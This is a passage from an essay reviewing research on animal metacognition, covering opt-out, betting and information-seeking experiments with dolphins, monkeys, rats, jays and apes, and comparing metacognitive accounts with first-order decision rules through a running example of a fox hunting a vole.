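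The drawback of this position is that it relies heavily on conscious feelings, which are harder to establish in a fox than anything else on the list. Proust argues that an animal needs them as a common currency for weighing confidence against risk and reward, and that rats and monkeys have brain structures similar to the human ones. But a brain could presumably weigh these three quantities without feeling any of them. If a fox used the right cues in the right way but felt nothing, Proust would have to class it with the camera, even though it searched just as well.

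Researchers also disagree about what the feelings concern. Proust quotes Carruthers and the philosopher Brendan Ritchie, who asked in 2012 whether an animal that feels bad when uncertain feels bad about the chance of being wrong or about the chance of missing a reward. The fox's unease could be about the gap ("it's dark in there"), the task ("this is hard") or the vole ("it may have gone"). Proust's own descriptions of such feelings, "this is difficult" and "this looks correct", sound more like remarks about a task than about a mind.

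Proust answers the point about reward with recordings from rats, in which some neurons' activity followed the accuracy of the rat's choice rather than the reward it could expect. This is good evidence against the reward reading, but the signal may still be about the smell rather than the rat's own judgement. A rat that has judged a smell to be mostly scent A is right exactly when the smell is mostly scent A, so a signal that the rat is probably right will normally match a signal that the smell is probably mostly A. The camera's contrast score is similarly ambiguous, because it is low both when the lens is out of focus and when a well-focused lens points at fog.

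Shea and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, take a position between Proust's and that of Carruthers and Williams. They accept that metacognition involves representing one's own cognitive processes, but think that most animals do this implicitly and use the results to control those processes. Humans are probably the only animals that also do it explicitly, which lets people coordinate their thinking with one another. On this view, the fox could have metacognition without any concepts, and perhaps without feelings. But the lower the requirements for an implicit representation, the harder it is to deny that the contrast score is one. Shea and colleagues would then have to exclude the camera on the grounds that its image is not a cognitive process.

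### Reading one's own behaviour

*Submetacognition*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, proposes that neither animals nor people normally need to represent or evaluate their own mental states, because they can read their own behaviour. The idea comes from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who argued that a low-ranking ape can mislead a dominant one by tracking where the dominant ape is looking, without representing what it thinks. An animal could track its own behaviour in the same way. A fox that registers that it has been round the log twice has a good reason to leave, whether or not it represents that it cannot see the vole. A camera could also do this by counting full sweeps of its lens and stopping after two.

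This proposal works better for the end of a search than for its beginning. When the vole first disappears, the fox has not yet begun searching, so it has no search behaviour to observe and something else has to make it turn its head. The abstract also refers to "inner observation" of behavioural states, and if these include a hesitation in the brain before the fox moves, the proposal becomes hard to distinguish from Proust's. According to Proust, research on humans has already found that the delay before a response, which looks like behaviour, comes from neural activity and produces a private feeling.

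### Words and predictions

Much of the dispute is about the word "metacognition". Proust says that many theorists see epistemic emotions such as curiosity as metacognitive feelings under another name. Carruthers now accepts a signal of ignorance that is metacognitive in a minimal sense, and Nagel describes Carruthers's current position as a kind of "model-free metacognition". Most of the theorists could therefore agree that something in the fox responds to missing or poor information and guides its search, and that this requires no concept of mind. Whether we call that metacognition makes no difference to what the fox will do, and the same is true of the camera, whose workings nobody disputes.

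The positions make different predictions about where the steering signal comes from. If the signal reflects how well the fox's vision is working, it should change when the fox's vision gets worse but the scene stays the same, as in the example of the dog with a cold.

Proust describes an experiment that tested whether confidence or the strength of a memory controls how long infants search for a hidden toy. Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider hid a toy in one of two boxes while infants of 12 and 18 months watched, then drew a curtain across the boxes for varying lengths of time. Each infant pointed to a box and then searched it, but the toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the experimenters could measure how long the infant kept trying. If only a fading memory controlled the search, its length should have depended only on the delay, whereas if confidence controlled it, infants should have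 searched longer when they had chosen the right box, as long as the delay was short enough for them to remember. The results fitted the prediction for confidence. But if memories vary in strength even after the same delay, a strong one could make an infant both choose correctly and search for longer, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out an explanation based on memory alone.

Carruthers's two accounts of how curiosity starts also predict different delays before the fox begins searching. If curiosity starts only after the competing possibilities have failed to produce a winner, the fox should take a moment to begin. A separate signal of ignorance could trigger curiosity, and so the search, almost immediately.

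Researchers also disagree about whether the ability animals show is an early form of human self-knowledge. Carruthers and Williams think that people know their own thoughts by applying to themselves the ability they use to read other people's thoughts. They point out that this ability appears in infancy, whereas children are late to become good at judging their own thinking, and adults are never very accurate. If our ancestors had an inborn capacity for metacognition, they argue, natural selection should have made it faster and more reliable by now. Couchman and colleagues reply that the first animal to read minds could not have attributed wanting to another animal without some experience of wanting. They add that no species seems to read minds without also having metacognition, though they admit that this fits more than one theory.

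In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers predicted that autistic people, who often find it hard to tell what others are thinking, would decline difficult tests as sensibly as anyone else but judge their own uncertainty less accurately. He, Williams and three colleagues later found this pattern in adults. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both the autistic and comparison groups. Carruthers and Williams take this as evidence that declining a test is not metacognitive, but concede that people might have two separate metacognitive abilities.

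Proust proposes two separate abilities, as do Shea and colleagues. To support her view, Proust cites a similar finding in three-year-olds, who skipped difficult trials sensibly whether or not they did well on tests of understanding other people's false beliefs. The separation counts against the view that an animal's handling of uncertainty is a simple version of human self-knowledge, but it can't show whether Carruthers or Proust is right. Carruthers and Williams suggest a further experiment that bears more directly on the fox. One group of people would search for missing information while rating their confidence in something else, and a comparison group would search while doing an equally hard task that had nothing to do with their own minds. If searching is metacognitive, rating confidence should disrupt it more than the other task does. Carruthers and Williams predict no difference, but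 that result would also be compatible with Proust's view, since she doesn't think that searching and explicit judgements of confidence depend on the same ability.

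## Tests in which animals may decline or bet

When a fox leaves a log where a vole may be hiding and eats blackberries instead, it gives up a chance of a good meal for a smaller but certain one. This makes sense if the fox is unlikely to catch the vole. Since the 1990s, comparative psychologists have offered animals a similar choice in the laboratory. The animal faces problems that range from easy to hard. On each one, it can try for the full reward or make an *opt-out response*, which lets it decline the problem, usually for a smaller but certain reward.

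Researchers look for two signs of metacognition. An animal that can tell when it is likely to be wrong should decline hard problems more often than easy ones. It should also be more accurate on tests it chose to take than on tests it had to take, a difference researchers call the *chosen-forced advantage*.

Suppose a monkey has to pick the correct one of two pictures, and it remembers the answer on 60 trials out of 100 and guesses on the rest. If it has to take every trial, it scores about 80%. If it declines the 40 trials on which it would have guessed, it scores 100% on the others. If it declined 40 trials at random, it would still score about 80%. Higher accuracy when the animal can decline therefore means that its choices followed something that varied from trial to trial and affected its accuracy, but it doesn't identify what that was.

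### A tone, a picture and a bet

J. David Smith and colleagues published the first of these tests on an animal in 1995, with a single bottlenosed dolphin. According to Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, the dolphin heard a tone and had to press one paddle if the pitch was exactly 2,100 Hz and another if it was anywhere from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. Its accuracy fell as the lower tones approached 2,100 Hz. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the trial with a very easy one, a tone of 1,200 Hz. The dolphin rarely pressed this paddle after low tones, but pressed it more often as the tones got closer to 2,100 Hz. It also wavered before responding to these difficult tones.

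In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) tested memory instead of hearing, and made the monkeys choose whether to take the test before they saw it. A picture appeared on a touchscreen and then vanished. After a delay, the monkey could take or decline a memory test in two-thirds of the trials, and had to take it in the other third. To pass, the monkey had to pick out the earlier picture from among distractors and touch it. A correct answer earned a favourite food and a wrong answer earned nothing, while declining always earned a food the monkey liked less.

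The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take, and they declined more often after long delays than after short ones. On some trials Hampton showed no picture at the start, so there was nothing to remember, and the monkeys declined nearly all of these tests. Crystal (2019) writes in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* that researchers came to treat this design as the gold standard. In the results Crystal reproduces from one monkey, the advantage on chosen tests appeared mainly at the longer delays.

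In a third kind of test, the animal answers first and then bets on its answer. *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace, 2007) describes a test of rhesus monkeys that had already learned to bet on judgements about what they could see. The monkeys saw six pictures one after another, then had to find one of them among nine. Before learning whether they were right, they chose between two bets, played for tokens they could later exchange for food. A high bet won three tokens for a right answer and lost three for a wrong one, while a low bet always won one. Betting high therefore won more on average only when the chance of being right was above two in three. The monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

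### A first-order rule with the same two marks

Suppose an animal has to say whether a tone is high or low. Each tone produces some evidence in its brain, which a single number *x* can stand for. High tones push *x* above zero and low tones push it below, but the system is noisy. For high tones, *x* follows a normal distribution with an average of +1 and a standard deviation of 1, and for low tones the average is −1. The animal follows a simple rule:

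1. If *x* is above 0.5, answer "high".
2. If *x* is below −0.5, answer "low".
3. If *x* is anywhere in between, decline.
4. If declining isn't possible, answer "high" when *x* is above zero and "low" when it is below.

When the tone is high, *x* is above 0.5 on 69% of trials, below −0.5 on 7%, and in between on 24%. The animal therefore declines on 24% of trials, and when it chooses to answer, it is right 0.69/(0.69 + 0.07), or 91%, of the time. When it has to answer, it is right whenever *x* is above zero, which is 84% of the time. The figures for low tones are the same. The problem gets harder as the averages move closer to zero.

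| Average evidence | Declines | Accuracy when it chooses to answer | Accuracy when forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 or −2 (easy) | 6% | 99% | 98% |
| +1 or −1 | 24% | 91% | 84% |
| +0.25 or −0.25 (hard) | 37% | 64% | 60% |

The rule produces both marks, since the animal declines more as the problem gets harder and is always more accurate when it has a choice. Yet *x* can be entirely about the tone. Similarly, someone sorting apples into red, green and in-between will put most of the confusing ones in the third box, even though they are sorting only by the apples' colour.

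The rule can also be described as metacognitive. The further *x* is from zero, the more likely the animal is to be right, so the distance could serve as its confidence, and 0.5 as the least confidence it will act on. Both descriptions predict the same responses on every trial.

Smith and his colleagues saw this problem themselves. In 2008 they published a model in which declining has a constant, low attraction, while each of the two answers becomes less attractive towards the middle of the range. The animal chooses whichever option attracts it most. As Crystal recounts, their simulations produced both marks, although nothing in the model represented the animal's own uncertainty.

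Crystal came to think that the 2008 model could explain some of his own results without metacognition. In 2007, he and Allison Foote had three rats classify noises lasting between two and eight seconds as short or long. Before the answer levers appeared, a rat could choose to take the test, earning six pellets for a right answer and none for a wrong one, or decline it and receive three pellets for certain. The rats showed both marks, which had seemed to be evidence that they knew when they didn't know.

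The model also fits the behaviour of Hampton's monkeys if a fading memory trace replaces the tone. The trace draws the monkey towards taking the test, but the monkey declines once the trace has faded below the fixed attraction of declining. The monkey also declines when no picture was shown at the start, because there is no trace. A similar rule could make a fox leave a log once its trace of the vole falls below a threshold.

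Measuring the two marks more finely doesn't distinguish the accounts either. Crystal treats an advantage of chosen over forced trials that grows with difficulty as part of the expected pattern. In the table, this advantage grows from under 2 points to 7. It then shrinks to 4, because no rule can sort good trials from bad ones when the evidence is almost worthless.

*Uncertainty monitoring and information seeking in non-primate animals* pools 11 papers on rats, pigeons, crows and bees. On average, the animals were 6 percentage points more accurate when they had a choice, and declined the hardest problems 30 points more often than the easiest. The paper concludes that these species can monitor uncertainty, though the results varied greatly between studies. The first-order rule produces accuracy advantages of about the same size, and declines its hardest problems 31 points more often than its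 easiest. The match is this close partly by luck, since different starting numbers would give different percentages, but because the rule can produce effects of this size, their size is not evidence against it.

Some researchers score how well an animal's bets separate its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well it does the task. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports scores above zero, on both memory and perception tasks, for four macaques that bet by how long they waited. An animal that simply waited longer the further *x* was from zero would score about 1.

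Evidence from the brain is harder to explain with the simplest version of the rule. Subias and colleagues report several studies of monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The monkeys could remember or perceive something but behave as if they didn't when they had to judge how well they had done. If the same *x* drives both the answer and the decision to decline, a fault that affects only the decision to decline must lie in the step that compares *x* with 0.5. The comparison would then be a separate process, which counts as monitoring in the broad sense, though it could still be a comparison of evidence about tones.

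### Cues in the test and in the animal's behaviour

The dolphin might not even have needed an in-between category. It could have learned that tones near 2,100 Hz seldom brought a reward, and pressed the third paddle when it heard one, just as it might avoid a fish that had once made it ill. Hampton suggests testing this by moving the task to higher tones, so that the dolphin has to tell 3,100 Hz from tones between 2,200 and 3,099 Hz. A dolphin that had learned to avoid particular tones would have to learn which of the new tones to avoid, whereas one that had learned to decline when uncertain should decline the new hard tones straight away.

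Experimenters have run transfer tests of this kind on monkeys. Kornell and colleagues' monkeys carried their betting over from perceptual tests to memory tests, which had different pictures and different reasons for error. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) reported successful transfer across several memory tests. In *An assessment of domain-general metacognitive responding in rhesus monkeys*, Brown, Templer and Hampton (2016) reported mixed results when monkeys that had learned to decline one perceptual test moved on to new perceptual and memory tests.

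Another control delays the feedback. Experimenters save up the rewards and penalties for a block of trials and deliver them together, sometimes in scrambled order. This makes it hard for an animal to learn which stimulus led to which result, yet monkeys still declined the hard trials. Delayed feedback is a good control for simple reward history, but it doesn't exclude the model in which declining has a constant attraction. Crystal says that model can explain these results too.

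A 1998 experiment by Smith and colleagues removed the visible cues instead. Monkeys saw a list of four random shapes, drawn from a set of 101, then a single shape that might have been on the list. Like people, the monkeys remembered the first and last shapes better than the middle ones, and they declined more often when the test shape came from the middle. Nothing on the screen showed where in the list a shape had been, so the monkeys must have been responding to something that varied with their memory of it.

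One of the two monkeys, Baker, declined most often when the shape had not been on the list, although he was very accurate on those trials and lost out by declining them. Hampton suggests looking at Baker's response times. Animals tend to be slower when they are about to make a mistake, so Baker might have learned to decline whenever he noticed himself hesitating, even when his slow answer would have been right. The dolphin's wavering could have given it the same kind of cue. In the betting experiment, too, slow answers were more often wrong and more often led to small bets. This link would survive a change of task, so transfer tests can't rule out the possibility that the animals were relying on their own slowness.

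Hampton calls such cues public, because an onlooker could use them as well as the animal could. In his example, a friend asks a psychologist whether they could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. The psychologist will say yes, but anyone who knew their profession could give the same answer. If a colleague asks whether the psychologist remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, the psychologist has to try to recall it, and nobody else can tell in advance whether the attempt will succeed. The psychologist then has *privileged access*, which is information about their own states that an outside observer of their behaviour would lack. Hampton thinks researchers can infer privileged access in animals only by ruling out public cues.

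This standard may be too strict, because people also use public cues to judge their own minds. Beran and Friedlein's *Monkey Judgments of Memory* describes an experiment in which rhesus monkeys bet more on remembering pictures that were easier to see, although they remembered these no better than the others. People make similar mistakes about their memories. The monkeys' error shows that their bets weren't based only on the strength of their memories, but it doesn't rule out that they were judging their memory, just as it wouldn't in a person.

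A recent experiment with birds lacked a control on which its interpretation may depend. Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, put a jay's favourite food under one of two red cups and shuffled the cups once on easy trials and three or four times on hard ones. The jay could lift one of the red cups, or decline and take its second-favourite food from under a blue cup. Seven jays each had 44 trials of each kind. Three declined between 71% and 75% of the hard trials, compared with 7% to 38% of the easy ones, and chose the right cup on at least 80% of the hard trials they took. The other four declined between 14% and 43% of the hard trials, and their choices on the rest were not reliably better than guessing.

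The jays could have decided when to decline by using the number of shuffles, which anyone in the room could see. Loconsole and colleagues reply that birds relying on this cue would have scored no better than chance on the hard trials they took. But a jay that was good at following cups and declined most long shuffles out of caution would also have scored well on the few it accepted. The experiment had no forced trials, in which the birds couldn't decline, so it cannot show whether these three jays did better on trials they chose than on trials they had to take. Each of the three took only about a dozen hard trials. Loconsole and colleagues suggest that boldness or self-control might explain why the other four behaved differently.

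### Choosing before the test

In many experiments the option to decline is on the screen at the same time as the possible answers, so the animal's choices could be explained by what Hampton calls *response competition*. A monkey that knows the answer has a strong urge to touch it, which overrides other responses. If it doesn't know, it has no such urge and is more likely to touch the decline button, even without a cue for uncertainty.

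Making the animal choose before the test appears, or bet after it has answered, removes the competition. Choosing first also prevents the animal from noticing its own hesitation over the answers, because it hasn't seen them yet. Hampton assessed the main experiments against these explanations:

| Experiment | Cues in the test | The animal's own behaviour | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
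| Dolphin, tones (1995) | possible | possible | possible |
| Monkeys, lists of shapes (1998) | ruled out | possible | possible |
| Monkeys, memory after a delay (2001) | ruled out | unlikely | ruled out |
| Rats, length of a noise (2007) | possible | unlikely | ruled out |
| Monkeys, betting (2007) | ruled out | possible | ruled out |

Hampton's own experiment provides the strongest evidence for introspection. The remaining alternative is that a monkey can be attentive or inattentive, and can tell which from its posture or level of arousal. It could then accept tests when attentive and decline them when inattentive. But this would explain why the monkeys declined when there had been no picture only if seeing a picture triggered the attentive state. Hampton tentatively concludes that introspection is the most likely explanation.

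An animal that has to choose before the test lacks some information that it might use to judge its memory. For example, a picture can seem familiar when it reappears even if the animal has not been keeping it in mind. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, six monkeys judged their memories accurately both before and during the tests, but when the task relied on familiarity, their judgments were most accurate during the test. An animal that fails when it has to choose first may therefore be able to judge its memory in other conditions.

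Benjamin Basile, Hampton and colleagues (2015) compared seven hypotheses about information seeking in rhesus monkeys, using a computerised task that let the monkeys see the answer again before a memory test. Six of the hypotheses did not involve memory monitoring: cues from the monkey's own behaviour, rote learning, surprise at a violated expectation, response competition, a general habit of searching, and using posture to keep track of the answer. The researchers found no support for these six. The monkeys asked to see the answer when their memory was poor, whether it had faded naturally or the experimenters had weakened it, as the memory-monitoring hypothesis predicts. Crystal considers this kind of direct comparison more productive than arguing over the details of particular models.

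Even so, "memory monitoring" could mean less than it seems to. Hampton describes several ways in which a monkey might assess its memory. In the simplest, it detects only a signal that a memory is present, without knowing what the memory is of. He counts this as introspection because the signal is private. In the model that Crystal favours for testing such claims, a strong memory trace makes the monkey accept the test and a weak one lets it decline, and Crystal doesn't count this as metacognition. The two mechanisms are very similar, but they differ in whether the monkey has a state that represents the trace or the trace affects its choice without being represented. Having the monkey choose before the test rules out response competition, but it can't show which of these mechanisms is at work.

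### Is the animal avoiding risk?

Carruthers and Williams think the monkeys are judging risk. On their account, an animal imagines what each option will lead to and feels attracted or repelled by the result. When a discrimination is hard, both answers seem likely to lead to a boring wait with no food, so skipping the trial feels better. The monkey represents the likely result of pressing a button. If it expects no food and the press does bring food, that expectation is wrong, whatever the state of the monkey's mind.

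The payoffs for the rats suggest that declining depends on attitudes to risk as well as on the ability to detect uncertainty. A rat that guessed would earn six pellets half the time, or three on average, exactly what it got for declining. A rat that cared only about its average number of pellets would therefore have had no reason to decline even the hardest noise, and would have lost food by declining any noise it could judge better than chance. The rats declined hard tests anyway, presumably because they preferred a certain reward to a gamble or disliked getting nothing. Such preferences don't explain how the rats knew which tests were gambles.

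In early experiments with two possible answers, macaques selectively declined hard trials but capuchin monkeys did not, and some researchers concluded that macaques had metacognition and capuchins lacked it. Carruthers and J. Brendan Ritchie suggested instead in 2012 that capuchins were less bothered by risk. When Beran and colleagues gave capuchins six possible answers in 2016, which cut the success rate of guessing from 50% to under 20%, the capuchins began to decline the hard trials.

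This is strong evidence against the view that the capuchins failed earlier because they lacked the ability. It is weaker evidence that risk explains the whole pattern, because an animal that monitored its own uncertainty would also have more reason to decline when a guess was less likely to be rewarded. To decline the right trials, a capuchin still has to tell which ones are risky, and it could do this from the stimulus or from how well it has processed the stimulus. Subias and colleagues consider it unclear whether capuchins are metacognitive.

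People show the same pattern of responses as macaques in these tests, and say that they declined because they felt unsure. Carruthers and Williams give these reports little weight. People are used to explaining behaviour in terms of thoughts and feelings, so someone who looks back on having declined will correctly put it down to uncertainty. That doesn't show that they were aware of being uncertain when they chose, or that this awareness, rather than the uncertainty itself, caused their choice.

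In 2019, Toby Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and two colleagues gave autistic and non-autistic adults two tasks with the same sort of material. In the implicit task, closely modelled on the monkeys' tests, people could decline a test. In the explicit task, they said how confident they were. If people monitor their own minds both to decline tests and to report their confidence, those who are good at one task should tend to be good at the other, but the correlation was near zero. Skill at reading other people's minds helped to predict performance on the explicit task but not on the implicit one.

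A near-zero correlation can also arise when the scores are unreliable. If random error made up 60% of the variation in each score, two tests of exactly the same ability would correlate at only about 0.4. But noise is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the explicit task was reliable enough to separate the two groups and to correlate with mindreading. The experiment is good evidence that declining a test doesn't draw on the ability people use to report their confidence. It is less direct evidence about monkeys, since people and monkeys might both use a separate, simpler kind of monitoring when they decline. Carruthers and Williams reply that anyone who believes this can no longer treat the monkeys' performance as a first step towards human self-awareness.

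### When judging one's chances would pay

If animals do estimate their chances of success, the ability presumably has some use outside the laboratory. In *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, Watson (2024) used a computer model to simulate the evolution of animals that each decide 100 times in their lives whether to try a task or decline it. Declining always gives a reward of 1. Trying gives a larger reward, *R*, if the animal succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the animal's true chance of success varies between decisions.

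Every animal inherits two traits. *M*, for metacognition, runs from 0 to 1 and sets how accurately the animal estimates its chance of success. *B*, for bias, runs from −1 to 1 and makes it more or less inclined to try regardless. On each occasion:

*estimated chance = true chance + random error + B*

*try if estimated chance × R is greater than 1*

The random error has a standard deviation of 1 − *M*, so an animal with high metacognition makes small errors. The model also subtracts a penalty for metacognition from the animal's lifetime payoff. Animals with higher payoffs have more offspring, which inherit their parent's traits with small random changes.

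When the chance of success hardly varied, the animals evolved a fixed bias and little metacognition. An animal that nearly always succeeds at a task does well by always trying, and one that nearly always fails does well by always declining. High metacognition evolved when the chance of success varied widely around one half and the reward for success was 2. It evolved most strongly when success was rare but very rewarding, with an average chance of one in four and a reward of up to 4.

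As a simplified example, suppose a fox's chance of catching a vole is 45% on half of all occasions and 5% on the other half, and a vole is worth four helpings of berries. The fox's chance averages 25%, so it gets one helping's worth on average whether it always hunts or always eats berries. A fox that can tell the two kinds of occasion apart can hunt only on the better ones, averaging 1.8 helpings' worth on those and 1 on the rest, or 1.4 overall. Watson gives a similar, admittedly speculative, example of an omnivore that can either eat plants or spend time and energy on valuable but elusive prey.

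Watson assumes in the model that the opt-out test can measure metacognition, and doesn't try to show that it does. The model also doesn't distinguish an animal's estimates about itself from its estimates about the world. It uses the estimated chance of success only by multiplying it by the reward, so an animal that misjudges its chance makes the same kinds of mistake as one that misjudges the reward. Watson accepts that the results would probably be the same if the animals were estimating the reward, which would be "less clearly metacognition". For example, a fox that hunts only when the vole looks fat enough would be judging the vole. Even a fox that judged its chance of a catch might do so from the length of the grass, without monitoring its own perceptions.

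## Tests in which animals may look before choosing, and how to apply them to hunters

A fox that walks round a log to look behind it doesn't know where the vole is and is trying to find out. An opt-out test gives an animal no chance to do this. Comparative psychologists call it *information seeking*, acting to gain missing information before making a choice. They test for it by hiding something from an animal, letting the animal look before it chooses, and recording whether it looks more often when it needs to.

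### The tube task

Marsh (2019), in *The Information-Seeking Paradigm*, credits the standard test to Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter, who introduced it in 2001. An experimenter hides food in one of two or three opaque tubes, which lie on a platform with their ends towards the animal. On some trials the animal watches, and on others a screen blocks its view. The experimenter then pushes the platform within reach, and the animal touches one tube to get whatever is inside. It can bend down and look through the tubes first. Looking wastes effort if the animal saw the food go in, but otherwise it has to guess unless it looks.

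Three chimpanzees and three orangutans took the first version, which had two tubes. They looked more often when they had not seen the food go in. On those trials, they chose the right tube 83% of the time if they looked and 45% of the time, close to chance, if they didn't. Two-and-a-half-year-old children searching for stickers also looked more often when they hadn't seen the stickers being hidden. Because apes and children look for things anyway, the task needs far less training than an opt-out test.

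In a version with three tubes, chimpanzees that saw the food on their first look kept looking unnecessarily about half the time. But in the two-tube version, apes that found the first tube empty chose the other one without looking into it on 27% of trials.

### Searching until the food appears

The main rival explanation, which Kornell and colleagues suggested among others, is a simple rule:

1. If you can see food or remember where it is, take it.
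2. If not, look around until you see some.

An ape that follows this rule reaches straight for the tube after watching the food go in, and bends down to look when a screen has blocked its view. The rule produces the selectivity that the tube task measures, although it contains nothing about seeing or knowing. A fox hunting around a log could follow the same rule.

Marsh describes two more rival explanations. Perner suggested that animals may look because they enjoy the sight of food. Response competition, which also arises in the opt-out tests, could explain the looking too, if an ape looks by default when it has no strong urge to reach for a particular tube.

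Several results don't fit these explanations. When an ape chooses the last tube without looking inside, it stops searching before it has seen any food. Subias and colleagues report that apes look less if the experimenter shakes the tubes and lets them hear where the food is. When looking takes more effort, apes skip many unnecessary looks but still make the necessary ones. They make more unnecessary looks when the reward is better, whereas response competition predicts that they would reach sooner.

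This evidence counts against a blind search rule, but a first-order calculation can explain the effects of effort and reward. Suppose an ape that watched the food being hidden gives the right tube a 95% chance of holding it, and an ape that didn't watch gives each of two tubes a 50% chance. Looking guarantees the food, so it adds an average of 0.05 of a reward for the ape that watched and 0.5 for the ape that didn't. If the effort of looking cancels out 0.02 of a reward, both should look. If it cancels out 0.1, only the ape that didn't watch should. But if the food is three times as good, looking adds 0.15 of the original reward for the ape that watched, so that ape should look too. These probabilities can be entirely about the tubes, like those Chrysippus' dog might attach to its three roads.

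Monkeys searching more freely also seem to weigh what they might learn. In *Freely foraging macaques value information in ambiguous terrains*, Shahidi, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) let four macaques search a grid of about a hundred woodchip piles, 21 of which hid food. The monkeys tended to move to a nearer pile after finding food than after finding none, but they never stopped exploring distant piles. They could learn where the food was, which requires only a first-order representation.

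In the tube task, monkeys are less selective than apes about when they look. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* reports that some animals skipped unnecessary looks when looking took more effort and others looked more when the food was better, but only one macaque did both. According to Marsh, monkeys can work out where food must be from seeing where it isn't, but they still look if allowed to. Hataji and Goto (2024), in *Information-seeking in mice (Mus musculus) during visual discrimination*, list lion-tailed macaques, capuchins, lemurs and ravens among the animals that have looked whether or not they saw the food being hidden.

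### One trial, a tool and two hiders

An animal might learn during an experiment that looking helps it find food. Rosati and Santos (2016), in *Spontaneous metacognition in rhesus monkeys*, removed that possibility by testing each of 120 semi-wild monkeys only once. The experimenter showed some monkeys two empty tubes, laid them on the ground in a V, and appeared to put a fruit into the far end of one. Half of these monkeys watched, while a screen blocked the view of the rest. From the point of the V, a monkey could look into both tubes at once. Other monkeys saw a single tube and could not see inside it from the middle.

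According to Scientific American's *Monkeys Can Think about Thinking, Too*, 27 of 30 monkeys looked first into the gap at the point of the V when the screen had blocked their view of the two tubes. Only 13 of the 30 that had seen where the fruit went did so, and fewer than a third went to the middle of the single tube. The monkeys that hadn't seen also took a few seconds longer to start.

This is very good evidence that the monkeys hadn't learned the response during the test, but weaker evidence that they knew they didn't know where the fruit was. A monkey that thinks the fruit is equally likely to be in either tube will find it half the time if it goes to one end and every time if it goes to the point of the V. A monkey that is nearly sure the fruit is in the right-hand tube can go straight there. At the single tube, going to the middle helps neither monkey. First-order probabilities therefore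 predict the whole pattern, and having two equally likely options could also explain the slow start.

If animals only follow a rule for finding food, they should not look for other things. Bohn, Allritz and colleagues tested this with seven chimpanzees and seven orangutans in *Information seeking about tool properties in great apes* (2017). Each ape saw a banana pellet that it could reach only with a long stick. At another table, it had to choose one of three sticks, a long one and two that were too short. On visible trials, it saw the sticks for five seconds before a low barrier hid them. On hidden trials, the barrier was there from the start, and the ape had to rise and look over it to see the sticks.

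The apes looked over the barrier more often on hidden trials, even in the first sessions, before they had searched for food in this apparatus. On hidden trials, they chose the long stick more often than chance only if they had looked. The barrier was the same in both kinds of trial when the apes chose, so they weren't simply responding to a covered table.

Bohn and colleagues concede that a broader foraging rule, covering anything needed to get food, would still fit their results. Another of their results partly supports response competition. When the near ends of the sticks stuck out from under the barrier, the apes looked less often, although the ends gave no clue to length. Perhaps seeing something to point at made them point too soon. Bohn and colleagues also suggest that apes may feel more uncertain when they can't see any part of a tool.

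In a different test, western scrub-jays chose what to watch. Scientific American's *Western Scrub Jays Are Capable of Metacognition* describes how psychologist Arii Watanabe let five birds watch two people each hide a wax worm at the same time. One person could choose from four open cups, while the other had one open cup and three covered ones. The jays spent more time watching the person with four open cups.

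This was the sensible choice, because a jay that could later search one cup at each site would find both worms if it had watched the four open cups. If it had watched the single open cup, it would find that worm and have a one-in-four chance of finding the other, or 1.25 worms on average. The rule about searching until food appears doesn't explain the preference, because neither worm was missing when the birds chose where to look. But the jays may have watched the hand whose movements were harder to predict, which would require some sensitivity to unpredictable events but no thought about what they would know later.

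### Capuchins that could look from above or below

In all these tests except the jays', the animals had essentially one useful way to look. Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, gave monkeys two, so that a monkey's choice between them might reveal what it was trying to find out. A monkey that registers what information is missing should choose the look that would supply it, while one that registers only that something is missing has no reason to prefer either.

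Nine capuchins at Edinburgh Zoo saw three cups on a transparent stand. A monkey could see into each cup's upper compartment by standing up, and into its lower compartment by crouching and looking up through the stand. One cup had food in the upper compartment, one had food in the lower, and one had food in both. The monkey pointed to a cup and received everything in it, so the cup with two pieces of food was the best choice.

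The monkeys began with transparent cups and then had one session of 16 trials with opaque ones, in which the experimenter let them watch the filling of both compartments, only the upper ones, only the lower ones, or neither. The monkeys then had five seconds to look before choosing. They needed to stand up if they had watched only the lower compartments, and to crouch if they had watched only the upper ones.

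The monkeys peeked more in the opaque session than in the transparent ones. But they didn't match the kind of peek to what they had missed. They stood up more often when they had seen none of the filling, but otherwise which part they had missed made no reliable difference. Whether they crouched or used both peeks did not vary reliably with what they had seen.

This experiment was flawed because the monkeys started peeking before the experimenter had finished filling the cups. Some got the information they needed early, while others missed the part they were supposed to watch. In a second experiment, Jordan and colleagues kept the table too far away for the monkeys to peek until all the food was in place. The same nine monkeys had another session with the opaque cups, and this time no kind of peek varied reliably with what they had watched.

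The third experiment was the main test of the food rule. Sixteen monkeys, eight of them from the earlier experiments, each chose among four cups, and only an open cup with food in it paid. Each monkey first saw the cups at a separate stand, so it could see which kind of problem it faced:

- All four cups were open and only one held food, so the monkey needed to look from below.
- All four held food and three had lids, so it needed to look from above.
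- The cups differed in both respects, so it needed both looks.

The experimenter then moved the cups behind a large screen, in random order, to the stand where the monkey would choose. On hidden trials, small covers still blocked the view of the cups from the front after the experimenter removed the screen. The monkeys peeked much more on these trials than when the cups were in plain view, but again the kind of peek didn't depend on the kind of problem.

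| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 9 | 9 | 16 |
| Peeked more when they couldn't see the contents from the front | yes | no comparison | yes |
| Fitted the peek to the missing information | no | no | no |
| Right cup by guessing | 33% | 33% | 25% |
| Right cup, contents in view | 61% | no comparison | 68% |
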